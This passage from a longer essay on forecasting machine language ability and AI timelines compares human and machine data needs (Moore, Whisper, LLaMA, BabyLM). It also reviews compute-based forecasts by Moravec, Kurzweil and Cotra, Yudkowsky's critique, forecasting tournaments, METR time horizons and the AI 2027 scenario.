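where g is the share of the grammar learned after n years, r is the learning rate, and E allows for some learners getting less English than others. If E × r were 0.2 a year (an invented value), a learner would know 86% of the grammar after ten years and 98% after twenty. The second decade would add only 12 points.

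In the best-fitting model, the learning rate held steady until the age of 17.4 and then fell. Native speakers kept improving until about 30, though most of their learning came in the first 10 to 20 years. People who moved to an English-speaking country had to start by about 10 to 12 to reach the level of those who grew up with English and another language, because later starters had too little time before their learning slowed.

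The psychologist Michael Frank pointed out that the estimated age of 17.4 had no margin of error, and that the scoring treated easy and hard questions alike. In *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, Chen and Hartshorne (2021) responded by adding new players, for a total of 1,131,401, and weighting the questions by difficulty. They also used a model that allowed a more gradual decline, and still estimated the drop at about age 18, with a margin of roughly a year either way.

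*Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2022) disputes the single critical age. It reanalyses the original data separately for each kind of learner and finds that a smooth decline fits better for native speakers, bilinguals and people who immigrated early. Only late immigrants and people who learned English abroad show a break, at about 19, which the paper suggests is an effect of schooling. If so, the human learning rate depends partly on how people live, which makes it even harder to apply to a program.

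### The same score at seven and at forty

The quiz results also show a weakness in developmental age. Hartshorne and colleagues found that even people who started learning English in their late twenties, after moving to an English-speaking country, eventually scored higher than the youngest native speakers, who were about seven. So at some point an adult learner has the same score as a native seven-year-old. A therapist who went by the score alone would give both the same developmental age, even though the child will keep improving for two decades and the adult may be close to her limit.

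The learning rate from the human studies can't be used to predict from a program's early progress when it will reach adult-level language. That rate measures how fast people learn English from the amount they normally encounter. HAL learned by a different method, from as much text as its trainers chose to type. The formula also assumes that any learner with unlimited time and a steady rate would eventually know all the grammar, and nobody knew whether that was true of HAL.

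### Moore's straight line

In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, Moore (2003) asked how much speech a machine would need to be trained on to recognise words as well as a person. Researchers at the time had a saying, "There's no data like more data", because training a recogniser on more recordings nearly always reduced its errors. Recognisers still made about ten times as many errors as people did.

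He started from experiments by Lori Lamel and colleagues on broadcast news. Their recogniser got 26.4% of words wrong after training on 8 hours of speech, and 21.0% after 140 hours. When Moore plotted the errors against the logarithm of the hours, the points lay close to a straight line, which means that every tenfold increase in hours removed about the same number of percentage points:

(26.4 - 21.0) / log(140 / 8) = 5.4 / 1.24 ≈ 4.3 points

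Removing the remaining 21 points would take about 4.8 more tenfold increases, to roughly 10 million hours. Different versions of the experiment gave estimates from 600,000 to roughly 10 million hours.

He estimated that a two-year-old has heard about 1,000 hours of speech, a ten-year-old 10,000 and an 80-year-old 150,000. The adult figures are crude, because he simply assumed that people spend a quarter of the waking day in conversation, listening for half of it, and another 3.7 hours a day listening to the radio or television. On these estimates, a machine would need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech. A machine trained on only as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong. He concluded that researchers needed new methods that would make the line steeper, because collecting more recordings would not be a satisfactory solution.

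The line is less straight than this makes it sound. In another of Lamel's experiments, with transcripts supplied for all the training speech, the errors fell quickly at first and then much more slowly:

| Hours of training speech | Words wrong | Points removed per tenfold increase since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.1% | |
| 1 | 33.3% | 28 |
| 33 | 20.7% | 8 |
| 123 | 18.0% | 5 |

A line through the first and last of these points reaches zero errors at about 3,300 hours, while a line through the last two reaches it at about 800,000 hours, the upper end of the range Moore derived from this set of experiments. The later points are the better guide, but if the curve keeps flattening, even 800,000 is too low. Early progress was as misleading here as it was with the learners of Dutch. Errors fell by nearly 20 percentage points between 0.2 hours and one hour, and at that pace transcription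 would have been perfect after another 80 minutes of speech.

Setting the target at zero errors also exaggerates how much data is needed, because people make mistakes too. On the line for the first experiment, the error rate reaches 2% at a little over 3 million hours, compared with 10 million for zero.

Counting hours of speech also leaves out the text that the recognisers learned from. Lamel's systems normally used more than a billion words of text to judge which words were likely to occur together. By Moore's own estimate, an adult hears about 14 million words a year and would need more than 70 years to hear a billion. A system trained on 135 hours of speech had therefore been given far more language than a two-year-old has heard, even though it had been given much less speech. When Lamel's team cut the text to 1.8 million words, the error rate after 135 hours of speech rose from 23.4%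 to 37.4%.

He gave no date for reaching the millions of hours. Two years later, in *Research Challenges in the Automation of Spoken Language Interaction* (2005), Moore tried to estimate dates by assuming that errors would keep falling by 10% a year. At that rate, the fivefold improvement he thought users needed would take about 15 years. Applied to published results, the method gave dates for reliable recognition of 1995 for spoken letters of the alphabet, 2012 for conversation, and 2030 for strings of digits, which involve only about ten words. Machines still could not recognise letters reliably in 2005, so he doubted the whole approach.

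### The hours that later systems used

Researchers found better methods. Microsoft's 2016 system used neural networks and roughly matched professional transcribers on telephone calls. It learned from about 2,000 hours of recorded conversation, a fifth of what a ten-year-old has heard, and from a great deal of text.

Engineers also collected the quantities of speech that had seemed out of reach. *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, a press release from AlphaGalileo, describes a test of two speech recognisers against English listeners. OpenAI trained the default version of one of them, Whisper, on more than 75 years of continuous speech, or about 660,000 hours. It trained a larger version, which did better than people, on more than 500 years, or about 4.4 million hours. OpenAI collected recordings from the internet that already had transcripts, and for the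 larger version it used an earlier Whisper to transcribe millions of hours more.

| Learner | Hours of speech |
|---|---|
| Two-year-old | 1,000 |
| Ten-year-old | 10,000 |
| 80-year-old | 150,000 |
| Lamel's broadcast news recogniser, 2000 | 140 |
| Microsoft's telephone system, 2016 | about 2,000 |
| Whisper, default version | more than 660,000 |
| Whisper, version that outperformed listeners | more than 4.4 million |
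| Moore's extrapolation to zero errors | 600,000 to 10 million |

Both Whisper totals fall within the range of the 2003 extrapolation. The match is partly luck, since Whisper uses a different method, covers many languages and still makes errors. But it shows that a researcher can estimate fairly well how much data a system needs and still misjudge whether anyone can supply it.

People still learned from far less speech than Whisper did. Eleanor Chodroff, a researcher quoted by AlphaGalileo, said that humans can match Whisper's performance "in just a handful of years". A ten-year-old has heard about 1/440 as much speech as the winning version was trained on.

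### Counting words

The gap is much larger for text. The classic figures for children, which Moore also used, come from Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who recorded 42 American families for an hour a month over two and a half years. Children of professional parents heard about 11 million words a year, children in working-class homes 6 million, and children in families on welfare 3 million. Later researchers had children wear recorders all day and found an American average of around 12,000 adult words a day, or about 4.5 million a year. At these rates, a child hears roughly 30 to 110 million words by the age of ten.

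Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that interrogators could not tell from a person, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11.7 trillion words. Against a generous 100 million for the child, the ratio is

11.7 trillion / 100 million = 117,000.

With the later average of 45 million words by age ten, the ratio is 260,000 to 1. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which more than doubles both ratios.

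These figures are the amounts of text the developers used, which may be far more than a machine needs to learn language alone. LLaMA also learned programming, several languages, and some law and medicine, and no ten-year-old knows all of that. Researchers have to train models on less text to find out how much language itself requires.

### Training on a child's share

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits models to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller class. Much of the text is transcribed speech, subtitles and children's books.

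The winner in 2024, a model called GPT-BERT, got about 86% on a grammar test that asks which of two nearly identical sentences is acceptable. People agree with the expected answers about 89% of the time. Trained on only 10 million words, the model still got about 81%. On a test of basic knowledge about objects and people, the model scored only about 58%, where guessing gives 50%. As many words as a child hears were enough for the model to learn most of the grammar but very little about what the sentences describe, which fits the distinction Mahowald and colleagues draw between formal and functional competence.

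Models can go through the same text many times, which children can't do with the speech they hear, and in 2024 the entries that used more computing tended to do better. In 2025 the organisers therefore allowed at most ten passes through the text. They also added a class in which a small model could learn from a larger one's feedback, and reported that the best entries in this class and in the main 100-million-word class beat the methods of earlier years. The feedback makes the word count harder to interpret because the larger model had learned from far more text, although children also learn from people who already know the language. For 2026 the organisers added a multilingual class.

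None of these models can converse like an adult. BabyLM suggests that a machine can learn grammar from far fewer words than LLaMa was trained on, but it doesn't show how many a machine needs to converse well.

### Words needed and words supplied

A learner that needs more words than a child can still finish sooner, because the time it takes depends on two quantities:

years = words needed / words supplied per year

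A child who hears 6 million words a year takes about 17 years to hear 100 million. Training LLaMa on 11.7 trillion words took roughly 80 days, judging from Meta's published computing figures. The model was therefore trained on 117,000 times as many words as the child heard, in about an eightieth of the time.

Judged by the first quantity alone, machines look hopelessly behind. The 2003 argument about speech comes close to relying only on that measure. It shows correctly that the methods of the time wasted most of their speech data, but such methods can still work if data become easy enough to obtain. HAL's makers had the opposite problem, since their program learned words quickly, but mainly from what its trainers typed.

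The 80 days are not a forecast, because they leave out the decades in which people wrote the text and put it online, and the years engineers spent on faster chips and on neural networks that could use so much text. A forecaster in 2003 would have had to predict all of these to get a date from the number of words.

### Where more words are not available

The gap matters when nobody can supply the extra words that machines need. Chodroff notes that speech recognition still faces considerable challenges in almost all languages other than English. Thousands of languages have hardly any recorded speech or written text, yet children learn them as easily as English. A recogniser that needs half a million hours of recordings is useless for a language that has a few hundred. It would be a great advance to build one that learns as efficiently as a child does.

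Developers can partly overcome this by training one model on many languages, so that what it learns from English helps with the others. This may be one reason ChatGPT did well in Finnish with much less text. The approach works less well for a language unlike any of the big ones, and it can't supply facts and expressions that nobody has written down.

The supply of text is limited even in English. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. This stock is about eight times what Alibaba used to train Qwen3. If text behaves like the speech in Lamel's experiments, where each further gain took ten times as much data, developers cannot repeat their past increases in training data. They can reuse text or have models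 write more of it, though nobody knows how much either will help. Once developers have used all the available text, learning more from each word will become much more valuable for further progress.

### Whether word counts are a fair comparison

Some researchers think the ratio of 117,000 means little, because a child gets much more than words. When a parent says "ball", the child may be looking at the ball or holding it, and can see where the parent is looking. A model trained only on text can learn about balls only from the words used around "ball". If each word the child hears comes with so much extra information, the two word counts measure different things.

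Moore made the same observation in 2003 but drew the opposite conclusion. He presumed that a child's task was considerably harder than a machine's, because the child hears speech mixed up with everything else going on, has to work out the connections herself, and gets no transcripts. The surroundings could make learning easier or harder, since a scene can show what a word means and also contain many other things that it might mean.

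Young children evidently learn language better from people who respond to them than from a screen. Long describes Jim, the hearing son of deaf parents, who by the age of three and a half had picked up some 50 words from television but very little grammar. Once people began talking with him regularly, he caught up with other children by the age of six. In an experiment published in 2003, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had nine-month-old American babies play with Mandarin speakers over 12 sessions. The babies learned to tell apart two Mandarin sounds that English doesn't distinguish, while babies who watched the same speakers on video did not.

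The evidence for sight is weaker. Blind children learn to talk only slightly later than sighted ones, so sight can't account for most of a 100,000-fold difference. A machine can learn some word meanings from pictures, though. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera one child wore on his head between the ages of six months and two years, and on what people said to him. Given a word such as "ball", it picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But BabyLM has also had a class for models that learn from pictures as well as words, and in 2024 no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models.

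Word counts also leave out what a child is born with. Turing had listed the mind's state at birth separately from its education, and a count of words covers only part of the education. Evolution may have given children a way of learning that is especially suited to language, while a neural network starts from random numbers. This could explain much of the gap, but engineers would still have to discover what evolution supplied or make up for it with more text, as LLaMA's developers did.

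## Forecasts from trends in computing power and test scores

Computers in 2003 were far too slow to train a model like LLaMA, even if someone had collected every word on the internet. But they had been getting faster and cheaper at a steady rate for decades. Since the 1970s, forecasters have estimated how much computing power a human-level machine would need and extended this trend to predict when that much would be available. More recently, they have extended trends in test scores in the same way.

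### The doubling formula

If a quantity now stands at q and doubles every d years, it reaches a threshold Q after

d × log₂(Q/q) years.

If computers are a thousand times too slow and double in speed every 18 months, they need log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 doublings to become fast enough, which takes about 1.5 × 10 = 15 years.

Errors in Q change the forecast date surprisingly little. Setting the threshold a thousand times too low leaves out ten doublings, however high the threshold is. The forecast date is then 15 years too early if d is 18 months, ten years if d is one year, and a little over three years if d is four months. An error in d matters more for distant dates because it applies to every doubling. If reaching the threshold takes 40 doublings, an error of six months in d moves the date by 20 years.

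So a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain's computing power and still predict a date within a decade or two of the right one. This holds only if the doublings continue and a machine with Q operations per second does what she expects.

### Moravec's comparisons with the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early forecasts of this kind. As a student working on computer vision in the early 1970s, he found that the laboratory's mainframe was much too slow for even this small part of what a nervous system does. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy's joke that the breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

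Moravec first compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and estimated that the brain performed about a trillion operations per second. The computers he could use performed a million. The cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade, or halving about every 18 months, and at that rate closing the millionfold gap would have taken 30 years. In 1974 he proposed closing it in ten, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme to connect a million of the new single-chip computers. He repeated the ten-year figure in 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*.

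For his book *Mind Children* (1988) he started from the retina, whose function scientists understood fairly well. A later version of the sum appears in Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

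In 1988, Moravec scaled his estimate from the retina to the whole brain by the ratio of their neuron counts and arrived at 10 trillion. For his next book, *Robot*, he used the ratio of their volumes instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 trillion.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Date |
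|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, with Apollo-scale funding | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | A supercomputer | about 2010 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| *Robot*, late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

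Moravec's first two dates depended on money that never came, a condition he stated at the time. Between the two books, he raised the required computing power tenfold and cut the price to a tenth, making the target a hundred times harder to reach. At the old rate of progress, that should have added about ten years. The date for a cheap machine moved much less because computing costs fell faster in the 1990s than before.

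His hardware forecasts were good. By 2004, years ahead of his date, several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations per second, but no supercomputer could talk like a person then or in 2010. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card for home computers that could do about 83 trillion operations per second.

In 1988 Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and he assumed that once people had such machines, they would soon develop the programs. Today's language models show that he left out the computation needed for training. LLaMa uses 800 billion operations per word piece, so at an ordinary speaking speed of about three word pieces a second it needs roughly 2.4 trillion operations per second, a quarter of Moravec's estimate for the whole brain. A supercomputer of the early 2000s was in principle fast enough to run the model. But Meta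 used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, which would have taken a machine doing 10 trillion a second some 120,000 years.

Estimates of the brain's computing power differed much more between forecasters than between Moravec's own forecasts. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower limit and 10¹⁷, from a count of signals between neurons, as the upper. He expected hardware to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. The thousandfold difference between the two estimates therefore shifted the forecast by 11 to 16 years, about what the formula gives for doubling times of 12 to 18 months.

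### Kurzweil's dates for translation and conversation

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built reading machines for the blind and sold speech recognition software, used trends in computing to forecast machines' progress in language. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he expected translating telephones in the first decade of the 21st century and a machine that passes the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that people would commonly use translating telephones by 2009. He also predicted that by 2019 there would be widespread reports of machines passing the Turing test, which knowledgeable observers would reject, and that machines would validly pass it by 2029. He kept the 2029 date in his 2024 book.

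According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Kurzweil said in 2001 that matching a brain took 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would do this in 2023. His threshold was 200 times Moravec's, but his date was seven years earlier because he thought the doubling time for computing power was itself shrinking. The RTX 4090 graphics card suggests he was too optimistic, since it provided about 400 times less ordinary arithmetic per dollar than he had predicted for 2023. The gap is smaller for the cheaper, less precise arithmetic that language models can use.

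Graders have differed widely on how many of Kurzweil's forecasts came true. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the book's 2009 predictions, and about 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, and more than half of the verdicts were plainly "false".

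Graders can disagree about the forecast of translating telephones. Phone apps that translated spoken English and Spanish existed by 2009, and Microsoft released a preview of translated Skype calls in December 2014. Apple and Google built call translation into their phones only in 2025. A grader can pass the forecast if the technology only had to exist, but has to call it many years late if people had to be using it commonly.

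### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor thought people draw on bodies, emotions and experiences that a machine could not pick up from text. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, and the winnings go to charity.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules, which settle most of what Turing left open. A committee with one member for each side and one in the middle picks three judges and three human "foils". Each judge interviews the machine and all three foils by text, for two hours each, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The machine has to meet two conditions:

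- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

This test is much harder than 15 minutes with a stranger, the longest that GPT-5 and LLaMa have passed in controlled games. It is also noisy, because a machine exactly as convincing as the human foils would meet the ranking condition only somewhat more than half the time. The rules require at least three trials per session but leave details such as how many the machine must pass to the committee.

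The machines that have done well so far don't settle Kurzweil's bet. Kurzweil rejected the 2014 Goostman result and expected a long period of dubious claims. No official session seems to have taken place since. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

### From running a brain to raising one

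Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to correct Moravec's omission. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one whose effects would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. She drew several possible answers from biology and called them anchors.

The simplest is the lifetime anchor. It treats growing up as the brain's training. Cotra assumed that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a person needs a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

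10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

She thought 10²⁴ would be too little, for several reasons. Models were already learning from far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. By her count, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of data. Babies may also be born with knowledge that a machine has to learn, and things people build tend to take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. She therefore multiplied by 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary, and got a median of 10²⁷.

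Her second adjustment was to rule out all values below 10²³ operations and reduce the probability of values up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if a few times 10²³ operations were enough, some company would already have spent the money and made a fortune. This change raised the anchor's median to about 10²⁸, and she eventually gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the first model that interrogators mistook for a person about half the time. That is 20 times the raw lifetime sum, but a fiftieth of her first median and a five-hundredth of her second. The figure for LLaMa is similar, at 3.8 × 10²⁵. For conversation, the raw sum was a closer estimate than the adjusted one.

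Cotra's point about data was still right. At three word pieces a second, LLaMa's training text would take about 5,200 of her 32-year lifetimes to read. But for each second of reading, Meta used only about 1/140 of the operations that she attributes to the brain, so the training took about 37 lifetimes' worth of operations. Cotra had written that the lifetime anchor was most likely to hold if a model much smaller than a brain, doing perhaps 10¹² operations per second, could learn from feedback that arrives within seconds. She thought this unlikely for a transformative model, but it is roughly what happened for conversation, since LLaMa gets feedback on every word piece.

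The argument about companies would have failed for conversation too. Cotra put the cost of a 10²³ training run at around a million dollars, so GPT-4's would have cost about $200 million at the same rate. Several companies could have paid that in 2020, but none had. This doesn't refute her forecast, because GPT-4 did not bring about a second Industrial Revolution. The close match is also partly luck, since the brain could plausibly do anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, which puts the lifetime sum between 10²² and 10²⁶.

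### Cotra's date for a transformative model

Cotra placed most of her weight on anchors that need far more computation. Three of them assume a neural network that runs on somewhat more computation than a brain, and differ in how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The medians here come from Epoch AI's summary and the weights from Cotra's own text:

| Anchor | Median operations to train | Weight |
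|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| As many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. The medians differ by a factor of ten trillion, or about 43 doublings, so the result depends heavily on the rate of doubling.

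Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She estimated about an 8% chance of a transformative model by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The estimated chance reached 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

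In 2022 Cotra moved her date to about 2040, a revision rate of -5. By 2026 even that looked late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to her assumption that better methods would make each operation about 30% more useful per year. Epoch AI later measured the gain at about 200%. She had taken her figure mainly from a study of image recognition, reduced it to be cautious, and warned readers that she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

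The forecaster John Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's model and to Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model with Epoch AI's data. Counting spending, prices and methods together, useful computation had grown about 10.7-fold per year, compared with about 3.6-fold in the models. A ten-billionfold increase would take about ten years at the faster rate and 18 at the slower one. With the corrected inputs, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. The comparison is evidence that the old inputs were wrong, but it doesn't establish that 2030 is right, because nobody yet knows how much computation is needed.

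### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, who had dismissed HAL's chances in 2001, argued in 2021 that no comparison with biology can predict when human-level AI will arrive. He presented the argument as a series of imagined conversations with Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra's employer. In his view the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing power, and they know almost nothing about how much a mind requires.

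Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec replies that an estimate of the brain's computing power is unlikely to be off by a factor of more than a thousand, and that even an error that large would shift the date by only ten years. Yudkowsky answers that the brain's computing power is the wrong thing to estimate. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use electricity so differently from brains that the comparison is worthless, and he expects the same to be true of comparisons of computing power.

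He adds that people keep discovering methods that need less computing power, so an estimate of the computing power needed tends to be too high if it is based on today's methods. He also finds Cotra's date suspicious because it was 30 years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked long before that forecasts always put AI 30 years away.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He read Cotra's estimate as a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI would take. Once somebody can afford to build a transformative model by brute force, somebody probably will, unless a cheaper way turns up first. On this reading, new discoveries can only make the date earlier, as Yudkowsky expected them to. But the limit holds only if brute force works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He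 suspected that scaled-up GPT-type models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

The joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away loosely fits the record. The wait Moravec predicted grew from ten years in 1974 to about 30 in the late 1990s, and Kurzweil predicted 30 years in 1999. A forecast of a few decades isn't necessarily wrong, since it has to be correct for some starting years.

The comparison with watts seems too strong. LLaMa holds a conversation on about a quarter of the operations that Moravec estimated for a brain in 1988, and Meta trained it with about 40 times the raw lifetime sum. Figures this close would be surprising if the brain gave no information about what machines need, since Cotra's anchors run up to 10⁴¹. However, they concern only conversation, and Yudkowsky was writing about general intelligence. He did better on timing. Astral Codex Ten points out that he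 was apparently right to expect a date well before 2050, although the new kind of AI he expected hasn't appeared and large neural networks have kept improving with scale.

### Forecasts of test scores

A forecaster who extends the trend in computing power still has to guess what machines will be able to do with it, while test scores measure what machines can do. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest that gave experienced forecasters prize money for accurate probabilities about several benchmarks. One was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 school and professional subjects, where guessing gets 25%. Another was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions.

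| Benchmark | Best score in mid-2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

Both results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90% likely. They had expected models to reach about 52% on MATH in 2025, so progress that they had predicted would take nearly four years took less than one. Steinhardt had thought the MATH forecast surprisingly fast when he published it.

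The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found the same bias in a larger group. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier contests. When it checked the questions that had come due three years later, it found that on four measures of AI progress, including MATH and MMLU, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The experts had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

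General forecasting skill did not help here. Superforecasters rely on how fast things have usually changed, which works well in politics and economics but badly when a trend accelerates. Their caution also affects longer forecasts. When Hadshar, working with the institute, put the tournament's predictions about spending and prices into Cotra's model, it gave a date decades later than Cotra's. In 2026, the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert still seemed to be underestimating progress substantially.

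### High scores without the ability

A forecaster can predict a test score correctly and still be wrong about the ability the test is meant to measure. One reason is that test questions, or close copies, appear in the text that models learn from. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models did almost as well on the new problems, so their scores mostly reflected real skill.

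Tests also leave out whatever is hard to mark. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer among the options, while a doctor has to think of the possible diagnoses. In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real programming tasks. The model's work passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but programmers who examined the work found none of it ready to use, because of missing documentation, inadequate testing and untidy code.

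A benchmark that once tracked a broad ability may also track it less well after hundreds of developers have spent a year working to raise their scores on it.

### METR's trend in task length

METR wanted a more meaningful measure than a percentage. It timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then estimated the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour.

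A month of work is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings from one hour. If the length of the tasks models can manage doubles every seven months, they would manage month-long tasks in the middle of 2029.

METR's estimate of d has fallen since then. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 196 days for the whole period since 2019 but 89 days for the period since 2024. It credited Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. From there to 167 hours is about five doublings:

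| Doubling time | Basis | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's data since 2019 | July 2028 |
| 4 months | Several estimates from spring 2026 | July 2027 |
| 89 days | METR's data since 2024 | February 2027 |

The dates differ by 17 months although they start from the same measurement. An error in that measurement would shift them much less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which delays the dates by a month or two.

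In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. It warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Until METR has longer tasks, nobody can tell from its chart whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

The horizon is also a poor measure of language ability, since a model with a horizon of five minutes on programming can chat very well. It is based on a success rate of 50%, which isn't enough for most jobs, and METR's horizons for 80% success are several times shorter.

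### AI Futures and its changes of date

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They used METR's trend in the scenario. Kokotajlo's own even-odds date was already 2028 when they published it.

One version of their forecast assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together, however many there are, end within

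4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028. Under steady doubling, a thousandfold error in the threshold shifts the forecast by ten doublings, or 45 months. With shrinking doubling times, going from ten doublings to twenty adds only about ten months. A blogger called titotal pointed out in June 2025 that the forecast therefore depended very little on how capable current models were, and almost entirely on the assumed 10% shrinkage. Some shrinkage is plausible, since a person who can do a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one, but the data could not show how much.

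The authors have since moved their dates both earlier and later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his date as around 2030. At the end of December the group published a new model, whose forecast for fully automated programming was about three years later than the old model's, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before full automation. In early 2026 they also graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

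In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reversed direction and moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's date for an automated programmer went from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. His date moved by about a year and a half within four months, a revision rate of roughly -4.5, compared with about +3 during 2025. The intervals between forecasts are too short for either rate to mean much, but he ended up close to the date he had given a year earlier. The three cited the newest models' strong programming and a faster trend in METR's data, for which they now assumed a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

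## What repeated surveys of researchers show

Kokotajlo and his colleagues are a few people who share a model, so changes to their forecast dates are weak evidence of what most researchers expected. Surveys cover more people, and organisers who repeat one with the same wording can calculate a revision rate for the whole group, though mostly different people answer each time.

### The first polls

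In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of what 82 experts expected from science and technology. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of all the answers, and answer again. The median forecast was 1972 for automated language translators and 1990 for a machine that could read the English questions in a standard intelligence test and score above 150.

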